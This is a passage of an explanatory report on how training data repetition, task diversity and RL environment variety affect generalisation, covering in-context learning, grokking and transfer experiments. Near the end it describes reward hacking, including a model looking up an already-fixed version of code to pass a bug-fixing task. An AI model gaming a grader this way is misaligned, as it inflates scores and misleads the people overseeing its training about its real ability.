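Repeating data does less damage when training discourages overfitting. One method is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that only weights the data keeps reinforcing stay large. Using ten times the standard weight decay cut Lovelace and colleagues' penalty constant by about 70%.

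In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how far such methods could go with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual setting, larger models did better again, and the trend pointed towards a lowest possible loss of 3.43.

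Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. Three models of 300 million weights each together beat the limit that the trend implied for a single model of any size. The best members for large groups had probably overfitted more than the best model working alone. This may be because each member learns different patterns, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Kim and colleagues estimated that larger groups of larger models could match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much data, even if the ordinary training had unlimited computing.

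These gains carried over to tests of ability, with the best group of models scoring on average 9% higher than the best ordinary model on three sets of questions. In further training on mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model given the usual training on 73 billion. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the benefit can be kept without running several models at once.

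To reduce computation, *q0* (2026) replaces the separately trained models with snapshots from a single training run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes slowrun, a public benchmark that fixes the data at 100 million tokens and leaves computing power almost unlimited. In some later stages of training, repeating data may work better than adding new data, as *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports for models that learn from long worked solutions.

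Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues mostly used 200 million, whereas the largest training sets held around 10 trillion in 2024. Kim and colleagues' curves predict that their gain will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test at full scale. If the fivefold gain holds, it would replace a little under two years of growth in training data at its past rate. That would postpone the shortage, and a series of such gains could postpone it much longer.

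### Better text instead of more text

A model can also learn more from each token if the tokens are better. This may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Google DeepMind's report put this fall at a factor of about three a year. Carefully selecting and rewriting the training text reduces the computing power needed, just as better training methods do.

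*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, compared models trained on different combinations of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 to separate the effects of the two. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

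By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the Transformer dates from 2017 and a comparison that begins in 2019 leaves out its arrival. The gains from better designs can also depend on scale. The experiment on Patel's website used nearly 60,000 times less computing than Chinchilla, so it may understate what better models contribute to the largest training runs.

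The share due to data is therefore uncertain, though probably large. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by a practitioner, argues that better data has mattered far more than most well-known technical improvements of recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that data quality may account for most of the gains, but adds that changing some statistical assumptions can shift estimates of the total gain by almost a factor of ten.

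Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often extrapolate algorithmic progress. If much of that progress came from selecting the best human writing, gains from selection will shrink once developers have found the best of it, and an AI doing the research would need another source of progress.

Developers have already begun to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer. Companies have put more effort into RL environments, text written by models, and demonstrations by paid experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown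 to billions of dollars a year. The head of a company that builds RL environments told the site, however, that there are only so many top experts to hire. Forethought judges that the shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up.

### What an average cannot show

The loss in a scaling law is an average over text from the same source as the training data, so a model can have a low loss and still predict some kinds of text poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, an older model with more than twice as many weights and about a fifth of the training data. Chinchilla predicted most kinds of text better, including web pages, legal opinions and program code, but it did worse on a collection of mathematics exercises.

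Rare tasks barely affect the average loss. If a skill matters for one token in ten million, a model could go from failing at it to mastering it while the loss fell by less than a millionth. The ability to invent a new research method has no direct effect on the loss, since the text contains no examples of the method.

Researchers cannot tell from a falling loss whether a model is learning general rules or only the tasks in its training data. If it is learning only those tasks, AI Snake Oil points out, more data will stop helping once the model has learned them all. To find out which it is learning, researchers have to know exactly which tasks it trained on. This is very hard when the data is trillions of tokens from the internet, but easy when they train a small network on a few hundred invented tasks.

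## Small-model experiments on how many tasks produce a general rule

Researchers who train a small network on tasks they invented can test it on a task they know was not in the training data, and can often calculate the best answer any method could give. Small networks also take little compute to train, so a team can train hundreds of them and change one thing at a time.

These experiments show that a model can learn a general rule by training on enough different tasks, and that this may take only a small fraction of the possible tasks. But the rule has worked reliably only on new tasks with the same form as the training tasks, and researchers disagree about whether it lasts through very long training.

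### A family of tasks that researchers can count

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran the founding experiment. Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example of the task consists of eight random inputs, x, and one output, y:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.25. Roughly, w is a price list, x is a shopping basket and y is the total on a smudged receipt. A small transformer receives up to 16 baskets and totals from one price list and predicts each total from the pairs before it. Its weights stay fixed during this process, so anything it infers about the prices comes from those examples. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

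Before training, the team drew M price lists at random and trained the network only on those. The baskets and the noise were new every time, so only the tasks repeated. The main runs used 128 million sequences each, so a network trained on 64 tasks got two million sequences per task, and one trained on 32,768 tasks got about 3,900.

### The best answer with and without a list of known tasks

Linear regression is a convenient choice because mathematicians know the best possible strategy in two different situations.

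Suppose the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. The best strategy is then to work out which of them the examples came from. Each known task gets a weight that depends on how badly it fits the examples so far:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and ∝ means the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The estimate of w is the weighted average of the known tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this method dMMSE.

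Now suppose that w could be any list of numbers from the same bell curve. The best strategy is then ridge regression, which is ordinary line-fitting with a slight pull towards zero:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of example inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula.

An example with one hidden number shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the new task is "multiply by 3". After one example, with input 1 and output 3, dMMSE puts 99.8% of the weight on "multiply by 2" and estimates the multiplier as 2.01. Ridge regression estimates 2.4. After 15 such examples, dMMSE's estimate is 2, while ridge regression's is 2.95. More examples won't bring dMMSE's estimate closer to 3, because 3 isn't one of the multipliers in the training tasks.

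### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's answers closely matched those of dMMSE. The network did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose further, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, which no method can beat. dMMSE, given the same training tasks, still did much worse on new ones.

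The team then gave the networks more training sequences without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the networks more specialised to those tasks and worse on new ones. With 32,768 tasks or more, it improved performance on new tasks and brought the networks' answers closer to ridge regression, even though matching dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

A network with too many tasks to store exactly might just keep a blurred copy of each one. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred dMMSE by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the network still outperformed it.

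Three things moved the threshold:

- *The size of each task.* Doubling the hidden numbers from 8 to 16 and then to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time, to about 2^15 and 2^16 tasks. If the network had needed examples from every region of the space of tasks, the number would have grown exponentially.
- *Weight decay.* More of it lowered the threshold, although it also made the network less accurate.
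- *The size of the network.* A network with half as many layers and half the width had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making that small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, while widening the main one had no effect.

The effect of network size fits poorly with the idea that scale alone produces abstraction. A bigger network can memorize more tasks, so it may need more varied training before learning a general rule becomes easier than memorizing.

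### Whether the general rule lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A strategy that relies on the list of training tasks fits the training data better. It is also more complicated, because the list gets longer with every task, while a general rule stays the same length. Their formula for the balance is

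log-odds of the memorising strategy = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. After fitting only three constants, they predicted the answers of trained networks very closely in regression and two other families of tasks. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty, so they memorised more.

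In this formula the advantage of memorising keeps growing with N, so a network may learn the general rule first and lose it later. The time before it loses the rule rises faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, and dispute the claim that more training beyond the threshold only makes a network more general. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small networks four times as long, and the threshold did not change. Both findings could be right if the drift is very slow, or if the networks were too small to specialise fully.

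Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived how much data each strategy needs in a simpler problem. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is just a set of frequencies for K words. The general strategy estimates the frequencies from the document itself. After t words, it gives each word a probability of

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K)

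The specialised strategy works out which of the D known topics the document has. The amount of data needed to learn the general strategy doesn't depend on the number of topics, but the specialised one needs more training tokens than D × K, the number of word frequencies that describe the topics. This is about 16,000 tokens for 512 topics and 32 words. Trained transformers followed both predictions. When there were many topics, they first learned the general strategy and then lost it as the training data grew. Cagnetta and Christensen call this loss "inevitable" unless regularisation, a small network or a limited training budget prevents it. They also object to the word "memorising", because the specialised network has learned the topics, not the individual documents.

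Other work separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data per task. In most experiments the total amount of data is fixed, so adding tasks leaves less data for each one. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, kept the data per task constant, and their network kept relying on known tasks at every number they tried, up to 256. When they let the data per task shrink, their narrowest network switched to the general rule at about 32 tasks and their widest at about 390. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of tasks. One arises because memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the time needed to form the general rule stays about the same. The other probably reflects how many tasks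 the network can store.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) works out the whole course of training for a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention. With 10 regression tasks, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell steadily. Tasks with more inputs needed more training tasks to reach the same result. Each task appears in only one training sequence in this model, so its results can't distinguish the effect of more tasks from that of more data.

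Looking for a single number of tasks that produces a general rule is misleading, because new tasks make memorising harder, while more data on old tasks and larger networks usually make it easier. For the argument about self-improvement, this favours adding new kinds of training task over adding more data on existing kinds.

### How different the new tasks can be

In the original experiment, the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead trained on only part of the space of possible tasks. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the full set of tasks formed a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the hardest test tasks lay around the opposite pole.

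When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. With larger caps, they did equally well everywhere, including the region left out of training. Noise in the examples raised this threshold to about 135°. The threshold was near 120° both in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, and in three, where it covers only 75%. The depth of the network made no difference either.

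To compare the number of tasks with their variety, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of 12 sizes. The results fell into three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, but similar | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many and varied | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Having many similar tasks did not make up for a lack of variety. The same kind of switch appeared with yes-or-no classification and with curved functions, though at different angles.

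Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved where the limit lies for a simplified one-layer transformer. The trained network can handle any task that combines the directions of its training tasks, a set mathematicians call their span. With enough examples, its error on such a task falls to the unavoidable noise, σ². In shopping terms, if some training tasks put prices only on fruit and the others only on vegetables, the network can handle a task with prices on both, even though its training data could never have contained one.

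If the new tasks also put prices on fish, the network fails. For tasks that lie at an angle θ outside the span, the error is

q × sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span. At 30°, the avoidable part of the error is already a quarter of its maximum, and more examples in the prompt don't remove it. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a six-layer network of the GPT-2 type.

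Variety also made learning faster in their experiments. Networks often show no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. When the groups of tasks shared some directions, the network learned those first and then quickly learned the rest.

A new task may have to lie within the span of the training tasks for a network to generalize to it, but that isn't always enough. Directions from even a narrow cap can be combined to make any other direction, yet Goddard and colleagues' networks had to be trained on a wide cap before they generalized.

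These teams use "out of distribution" differently. Goddard and colleagues regard the new tasks in the founding experiment as in distribution because they came from the same source as the training tasks. Kwon and colleagues apply "out of distribution" to combinations that had no chance of appearing in training. The teams agree much more about what the networks can do, which is to handle new numbers in a familiar formula and new mixtures of familiar directions. In earlier experiments that Goddard and colleagues review, transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks and, even after varied training, largely failed when the relation between the examples and the answer changed.

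### A rule found inside a network

Success on new tasks is indirect evidence that a model has learned a general rule. In a few small networks, researchers have found the rule itself by inspecting the weights.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. A jump like this, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

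The network had learned to add by turning around a circle:

1. It converts each number into an angle. For the number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k sets how fast the angle grows.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with the standard formulas for sines and cosines, which gives the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine. The cosine is 1, its highest value, if c is correct, because the turns then cancel out.

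A single speed would separate neighbouring answers poorly. At the slowest speed (k = 1), an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five speeds (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

The network did no better than guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from it, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. This is strong evidence that the network was using this method, which nobody had programmed into it.

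The rule had also formed gradually. The network first memorised the sums, then built the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers as weight decay removed them. Test accuracy jumped only in that last phase. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a different type of network. Some networks trained on very noisy answers got only 0.40% of sums right, but researchers who extracted the pattern in their weights and tidied it up got 95.8%, so the usual test would have missed a rule that had mostly formed.

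Weight decay favours the rule for much the same reason that many tasks do. Memorising requires some extra weight for each sum, while one rule covers them all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. This theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising after further training on much less data. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularisation such as weight decay, though other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay.

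This is the clearest evidence for the second link in the chain, that lower error can come with real abstraction. However, few research problems resemble this one, in which the network was trained on nearly a third of all possible sums and one exact rule covers all of them.

### Correct outputs from a disordered network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrary example. It concerns a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a colour. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network with the same structure as the skull's and trained it in the ordinary way to produce the same picture.

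The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them in very different ways. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry from its early layers onwards. Changing one of its weights might widen the mouth or close an eye, but the result is still a skull. The trained network shows no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces and mixes up ideas that should be separate.

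Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. In their example, GPT-3, a 2020 model, added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly three times out of three, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. If it had one general method of adding, the objects should not have mattered. Newer models make fewer such errors, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the problem could remain even when the answers are correct, and would do most harm where training data is thin, such as at the edge of human knowledge. If they are right, this would weaken the third link, from general abilities to original research.

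The skull is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Training used every pixel of the picture, so there were no new cases to test the network on, and it could reproduce the picture without using the symmetry. The bred network came from a long line of different pictures, in which visitors kept the changes they liked, so its training was, in a sense, far more varied. The comparison shows that a network can produce perfect output by a disorderly method, but it doesn't show that training on many tasks leads to the same disorder.

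*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that ordinary training can do better. It added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first network when that activity was easy to compress. On division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a 97-hour clock), an ordinary network fitted the training data within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. In the best setting, the extra reward made grokking about 12 times faster. Without weight decay, the speed-up could exceed 100-fold. Order inside a network seems to help it generalise, at least when the problem has a regular solution.

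### What carries over to large models

The general mechanism probably carries over to large language models. They are also transformers, and a rule that covers a million cases should take less capacity to store than a million answers, whatever the size of the network. Researchers have also seen grokking outside arithmetic. The number of training tasks needed grew only in proportion to the size of each task, which is encouraging because nobody could cover every possible task in language or research.

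The task counts in these experiments don't carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them, so no one can say whether a language model is above or below its threshold. Training conditions also differ. Larger networks can hold more special cases, which favours memorising. But pretraining usually goes through its text only a few times, compared with thousands of passes in the grokking experiment, so a model has less chance to memorise. Reinforcement learning that repeats a small set of tasks many times looks more like the conditions in which these small networks became specialised.

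A larger problem for the self-improvement argument is that the new tasks in these experiments have the same form as the old ones. A network that has learned to find any price list has never been given a task where the total depends on something other than prices. Much AI research also stays within a familiar form, such as finding the best settings for a known method, and there the experiments support the hope that varied training will produce general skill. Inventing a new method is more like discovering that the formula is wrong, which these experiments don't test.

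Training on many different formulas might let a network treat a new formula as another case of something more general. That may be true of language models, whose training is far more varied than anything in these experiments. But the thresholds measured so far count tasks within one family, so we can't infer from them how many families a network would need before it could handle a new one.

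## Experiments that train language models on more tasks and environments

Researchers trained the small networks on many tasks from one family, such as working out different price lists. A language model can train on hundreds of families at once, so researchers can leave some families out of training and test whether the model still improves on them. It usually does, but only by a few percentage points, whereas training often adds tens of points on new problems from the families the model has practised.

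### Attempts, tasks and environments

The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things people mean by "scaling up environments." Suppose a model is learning to buy things on a simulated shopping website.

- *Trajectory scaling* adds more attempts at the same purchases. A trajectory is the record of one attempt.
- *Task scaling* adds new shopping requests on the same website.
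- *Environment scaling* adds settings with different rules. The new setting might be a website with other buttons and another kind of search, or a household where the model has to find a cup and clean it.

Two programs count as different environments only if the model could tell them apart by acting in them and observing the results. Rewriting a website's code without changing its behaviour therefore doesn't create a new environment.

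Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue that only environment scaling teaches a model to work out unfamiliar rules, because a model that always practises under the same rules can take them for granted. They concede that more tasks may be enough for a model that will work in only one setting. AI research falls between these two cases, because researchers edit code, run it and read the results in every project, but a new kind of network may respond to changes in ways that no earlier one did.

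Between 2021 and 2023, several groups fine-tuned language models on large collections of tasks written as instructions. This "instruction tuning" made the models better at tasks they had not seen. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that adding tasks mattered more than adding examples, as *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### More kinds of problem

Zeng and colleagues tested the same idea for RL. They built 400 environments by hand, each with a problem template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. In one environment the model sorts a list of numbers, and in another it fills in a Sudoku. Many use problems whose answers can be much easier to check than to find. In the calculus environment, for example, the program picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to work back to the original. Each environment starts with its easiest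 problems and moves up a level whenever the model gets 90% of the current level right.

For the main test, the team held back 50 environments and trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every model did better on the 50 unseen environments as the number of training environments rose. Because even a single environment can generate as many problems as the training can use, this improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

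They then used all 400 environments to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had almost stopped improving after over 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours in the new environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours of the original training raised it by 0.49 points. This comparison slightly favors the new environments, because they provided fresh problems at a suitable difficulty while the original training repeated familiar ones. In a second comparison, which started from a model with no RL for reasoning, training in the 400 environments led to a score about 2 points higher than an equal amount of training on 103,000 mathematics problems.

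These 400 environments are closer to 400 families of tasks by Zhang, Kong and colleagues' definition, because the model always reads one problem and writes one answer. They are still a good test of whether practice on many families helps with a new one, a question the small-network experiments left open.

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) went further by automating the construction of environments, turning 4,973 programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. With the amount of training fixed, going from 8 environments to 2,739 raised the average score of a model with four billion weights by roughly two points. Training on the full set raised this model's score on five benchmarks from 35.91% to 54.25%. But training on an ordinary set of 7,500 mathematics problems raised it to 52.04%, so RL on ordinary problems was enough to produce most of the gain. Zeng and colleagues' environments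 raised it to 53.52%, but on a smaller model their environments did slightly worse than the ordinary mathematics problems (37.80% against 38.89%). Three of the five benchmarks test mathematics, which favours the mathematics set.

The cleanest comparison of variety and volume is on programming. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, first gave a model with eight billion weights either 25,000 or 81,000 real contest problems. Progress levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set helped little. They then compared two sets of 20,000 artificial problems. In one set, every problem asked for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. The other set had 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others:

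- predicting what a program will output
- finding an input that would produce a given output
- finding an input that makes a program fail its test.

The model trained on the mixed set did better in mathematics, which neither set contained. In contest programming, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. Since both sets had the same number of problems, these results support the small-network finding that adding new kinds of task improves generalisation more than adding data on old kinds.

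There is less evidence on how quickly the benefit of extra environments runs out. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 85 environments in which a model calls software tools, for instance to book a hotel. They trained models on 50, 75 and all 85 environments. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally.

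Across four tests of tool use, training on the 85 environments raised the average score of an eight-billion-weight model from 29.23 to 33.40. Training on a rival collection of 526 environments lowered it slightly, to 28.65. Training on a large number of environments therefore does not guarantee better performance on other tasks. The 85 environments also reduced the model's score for telecoms customer service, which is part of one of the tests, from 21.93 to 13.16.

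### Transfer to unfamiliar environments

Puzzles with one answer leave out much of what makes a new setting difficult. An agent (a model that takes many actions in a row) also has to learn which actions are available and what the environment's responses mean. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* using five text-based environments: a shopping site (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

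Within one environment, practice carried over very well to harder tasks. A model with seven billion weights that trained only on the easy shopping tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Transfer between environments was much weaker. For the same model, the changes in percentage points were:

| Environment used for training | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
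| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments it was trained on and 3.4 points in the others. The largest transfer was 18.5 points, from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the important details, which is useful in both environments.

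Developers can still cover many environments without much transfer between them. When Xi and colleagues trained the shopping model further on TextCraft, it did slightly better on TextCraft than a model trained only on that environment, and its shopping score barely changed (86.3% against 86.5%). Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. This supports the strategy of adding environments until they cover everything that matters, at least for skills that developers can build environments for.

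Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got more discouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. They trained it from two starting points, in one environment at a time, using WebShop, ALFWorld, a laboratory simulator called SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Training raised the score in the chosen environment by 20 to 61 points, but lowered it in 16 of the 18 tests on other environments. For instance, training on ALFWorld's household chores cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. Some of that loss may reflect a weak starting point, since the original model could hardly shop at all and had only just learned to in 20 steps of RL. From the other starting point, which included worked examples of shopping, the score fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%.

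Liu and colleagues also looked for properties of an environment that limit the damage to other skills. Training on Sokoban and SciWorld preserved those skills best. Both environments give the model a lot of text to read at each step and require long plans. Realism seemed to matter little, as the abstract Sokoban did better than the more realistic household environment. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the team tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to what the model saw in half of its training attempts. This usually helped. For instance, the ALFWorld score was 21.9% before training on WebShop. It fell to 17.0% after training without the irrelevant text and rose to 25.8% after training with it.

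Letting the model reason in writing before each action had a larger effect. After training on ALFWorld's household tasks with such reasoning, the model scored 30.5% on WebShop, while a model trained without it scored 1.0%. The model trained without it had still gained 51 points on the household tasks, probably by learning shortcuts that worked only there. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that a skill will carry over to other tasks.

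Mehta (2026), in *Corecraft*, reports better transfer from training a much larger open model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated customer-support department. According to the full paper, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the model has 357 billion weights, with 32 billion active at a time. It trained on 1,000 tasks, and its success rate on 150 others from the same department rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its scores also rose on two outside tests, by 4.5% on calling several tools at once and by 7.4% on retail customer service. Mehta credits the realism of the tasks and the expert-written marking schemes. The Sokoban result casts doubt on whether realism was essential, and the retail test is close to the training.

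The largest transfer comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular scene. Training on a single task made the model worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. As the number of tasks grew to 144 (12 objects, each in 12 scenes), its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 points for new objects.

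The kind of variety mattered. Training with more objects helped with new objects and new scenes, but training in 16 scenes with a single object hardly helped with new objects. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grip, but with the best training method the model got much worse at picking up wine bottles. Variety alone was not enough. Methods that learned to estimate the value of each possible movement generalised far better than one that only imitated successful attempts. On a second set of tasks, which were much less alike, broader training reduced forgetting but produced no gains on new tasks.

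In these experiments, transfer depended mostly on how similar the test was to the training. It can be large between tasks as similar as picking up a fork and picking up a spatula. Training on household chores changed scores on a shopping site by a few points in one study and lowered them in another. On tests of general reasoning, training on hundreds or thousands of kinds of puzzle led to scores about two points higher than training on a good ordinary set of mathematics problems.

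These figures may understate what the leading models can do. Most of the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and a model that learned more in pretraining may make more connections between environments. GLM 4.6 is the main exception, and its gains outside the training environment were fairly large compared with its gain inside it. But the figures may overstate transfer to research, because none of the tests measured AI research, and most were short, had answers that a program could check, and resembled something in the training.

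### What a model can overfit in RL

An RL environment can generate unlimited new problems, so a model may do well on problems it has never seen even if what it learned doesn't work outside that environment. For example, it may have overfitted to the template the problems share. Xu, Xiao and colleagues point out that an environment that generates longer and longer lists to sort repeats the same puzzle with the same pitfalls, and learning can stop once the model has mastered them. Sancaktar and colleagues saw a related effect. When most of their artificial problems were easy, scores on easy contest problems rose but scores on medium ones fell.

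A model can also overfit to the interface. BabyAI shows the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that their model came to depend on this list. Its score on WebShop, which has no such list, fell from 28.59% to 10.25%. Training in other environments beforehand did not prevent this drop. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but 23.0% after further training on BabyAI.

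The most troublesome case is overfitting the grader, usually called reward hacking. The model finds a way to score highly without doing the task, and RL reinforces that behaviour, so the score rises without a matching gain in ability. Barber and Denain give the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug in an old version of a software project and looks up the later version in which the developers had already fixed it. Extra attempts at the same task make reward hacking worse because they give the model more chances to find a loophole.

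### How companies build environments

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell environments to them, for a newsletter from Epoch AI. A programming environment is often a copy of a software project with a failing test that the model has to make pass. Other environments imitate a product such as Excel, a holiday-rental site or a financial terminal, and each one can support hundreds of tasks. Demand was growing fastest for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

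Each task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000. The start-up Mechanize estimated that training uses around $2,400 of computing power per task, so a bad task can waste more money in training than it cost to make.

A task is useful only within a certain range of difficulty, because of how the usual RL method works. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a weight of

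(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the success gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted models to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

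Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the top requirement, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A grader needs many rounds of repair before it is hard to cheat. One founder said that it is not especially difficult to find experts to write tasks, but that it is difficult to manage them and check their work. A researcher complained that many imitation websites were buggy and useless for training. The quality of environments is therefore harder to scale than their number, which may be why a large collection can do less good than a small one.

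AI can take over some of this work. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models build environments, but people still had to check the results, so the researchers built all 400 by hand. Xu, Xiao and colleagues avoided some of this checking by starting from contest problems that already had correct solutions. Their system uses a generator to produce new inputs for a problem and keeps the generator only if several independent solutions give the same answers. In *EnvFactory*, one agent writes the environment and another tests it and sends back error reports.

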